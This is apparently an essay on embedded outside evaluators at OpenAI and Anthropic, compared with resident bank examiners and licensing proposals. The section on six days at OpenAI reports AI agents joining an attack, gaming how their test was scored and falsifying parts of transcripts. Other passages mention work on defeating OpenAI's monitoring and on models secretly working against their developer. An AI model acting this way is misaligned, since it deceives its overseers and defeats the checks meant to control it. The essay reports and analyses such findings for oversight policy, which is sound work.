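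OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
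| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Company's control over publication | Can require redactions but cannot veto the report | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions, and bars results on models used only internally |

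*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the other two agreements. METR will start with misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but its role as an evaluator is awkward if OpenAI might still buy it.

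OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and office costs but does not otherwise pay it. METR also has a policy of refusing payment for such assessments, though it accepts free use of models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if it owns no shares.

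OpenAI's rules on interviews are stricter than those for an American inspector general, who can hear from employees in confidence. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

Transluce can bypass OpenAI's managers by taking disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This gives the committee's part-time members some evidence unedited by executives.

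### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 shows how much outside evaluators can learn from this kind of access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in how OpenAI scored their test than in stealing the answers. They also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

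The investigators could learn this only because OpenAI gave them the agents' written reasoning. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems or test the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

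OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators checked this larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The extra material led them to expand and revise their report substantially. Without those invitations, they would have had to rely on a sample chosen by the company they were investigating.

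The evaluators also depended on OpenAI to read the transcripts, which were so long that the team delegated much of the analysis to one of OpenAI's own models. The model's judgement was often unreliable, and the team could check only part of its work.

Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their candour is reassuring, but an inspector general who needed an agency head's invitation to start the next inquiry would also be tempted to write reports with that invitation in mind.

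### More access, more redactions

METR's work at Anthropic shows that better access can leave readers with less evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing.

In November METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

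METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published that. But so much evidence is redacted that outsiders have little way to judge which is right.

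Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view. This would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. But companies have real secrets to protect, and evaluators can be hacked. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could check the first one's reasoning without publishing the companies' secrets.

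### What resident bank examiners can do

Amodei's comparison with banking is helpful mainly because examiners have worked inside banks for decades. American regulators keep teams at the largest banks all year. The examiners meet managers, read board papers and internal audits, test parts of the business and rate the bank's condition. When they find a weakness, they can tell the bank to fix it by a deadline. Their legal position is very different from METR's.

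| | Resident bank examiner | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Has a legal right to examine them | Sees what the company agrees to show |
| Interviews | Can question officers under oath | Can ask for a conversation |
| Obstruction | Is a federal crime | Is at most a broken agreement |
| Unfixed problems | The regulator can issue orders, impose fines and remove executives | Can publish findings, within agreed limits |

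Embedded assessors have one advantage over bank examiners. METR can at least tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic, while bank examiners' findings are generally confidential, so depositors do not hear about a bank's weaknesses until it is too late.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its staff had not done more to prevent the crisis. In his 2009 report, Beim described employees who were afraid to contradict their bosses and looked for consensus before acting. Some interviewees thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and pursued them less forcefully. One said he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

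These were opinions, and after a crisis people may exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming. But the examiners had strong legal powers and still deferred. They relied on bankers to explain complicated businesses, and it was easier to get explanations from bankers who liked them. METR's staff depend on goodwill even more, because they have no legal powers.

Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. They dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, and the New York Fed said the reason was her performance.

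Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings. In one, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman deal "legal but shady". The New York Fed let the deal go ahead. The recordings support Beim's description of the culture, but they do not prove why Segarra lost her job.

A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit. The law protected employees of bank regulators who reported breaches of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the Fed guidance she had relied on was neither. An embedded assessor who reported that a developer had ignored a voluntary safety promise could lack protection for a similar reason.

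### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners can also find the right problems but act too late. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had 31 open supervisory warnings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review that April. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they identified problems, they did not make the bank fix them fast enough. In 2022 they began drafting an agreement to force improvements, but it was unfinished when the bank failed. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

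Waiting for more evidence is often sensible, but it gives a fast-growing company time to take more risks. The problem is worse for evaluators working inside AI developers, because a new model may replace the one they are assessing before they finish.

### Does distance make examiners tougher?

Research on banks suggests that examiners supervise less effectively from a distance, which is a drawback of moving them out of the building to prevent capture. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela (2021) studied what happened when a federal regulator closed local offices. Banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby, apparently because local examiners had known things that were hard to learn from a distance.

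Rotation looks more promising. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting some American banks on a schedule fixed in advance. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

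Both studies mostly concern banks much smaller than those with resident teams, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest keeping evaluators close but having a second group, with different loyalties, repeat some of the work. METR already has the advantage of seeing several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models but approved which private information it could disclose.

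Outside evaluators can do some narrow jobs in a short visit. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Judging whether a company routinely ignores warnings takes longer.

### Who can end the access

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, but METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that Gyges's test for a meaningful check is too strict, because a watchdog without power over a company can still embarrass it.

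Anthropic could end METR's access, but doing so would break a public promise by its chief executive. The White House accord would be less of an obstacle, because it only calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, and Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI can let its pilots expire on their end dates, much as a president can leave an inspector general's post vacant. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and few people will notice if it never happens.

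METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing a developer's cooperation would not bankrupt it, but it would lose the evidence it needs for its work. Companies can therefore reward a cooperative evaluator by inviting it back, without paying anything.

### Licensed or publicly assigned evaluators

Some proposals would take part of this choice away from developers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, suggested that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to use one. The government would set the results regulators had to achieve and withdraw licences from those that failed. Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, proposed accrediting AI auditors and creating a board to oversee them. The United States already does something similar in accounting, where auditors of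 listed companies must register with a public board that inspects their work and can bar them.

Licensing evaluators would still let each developer pick the most lenient one. A public body could prevent this by assigning evaluators to developers. Pollution audits in Gujarat became far more accurate when auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool. METR and Transluce already operate without fees from developers, so central payment would help them less than a legal right to see records. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of qualified evaluators, and there are currently few.

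Clark, who had proposed licensing in 2019, later co-founded Anthropic, whose own proposal is more modest. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

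There is a reasonable case for waiting to introduce licences. Cotra argues that companies' claims about safety are still too vague to verify and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An exam based on today's methods could soon be out of date and might favour large consulting firms over small research groups.

However, Congress could address conflicts of interest and access before anyone settles those scientific questions. It could bar evaluators from owning shares in a developer they assess or negotiating a sale to it, and give them a right to the records they need. It could require a developer to give a regulator its reasons before ending an evaluator's access. A similar rule did not stop Trump from firing IGs without notice in January 2025, so this one would need a penalty, such as a ban on releasing new models until another evaluator has started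 work.
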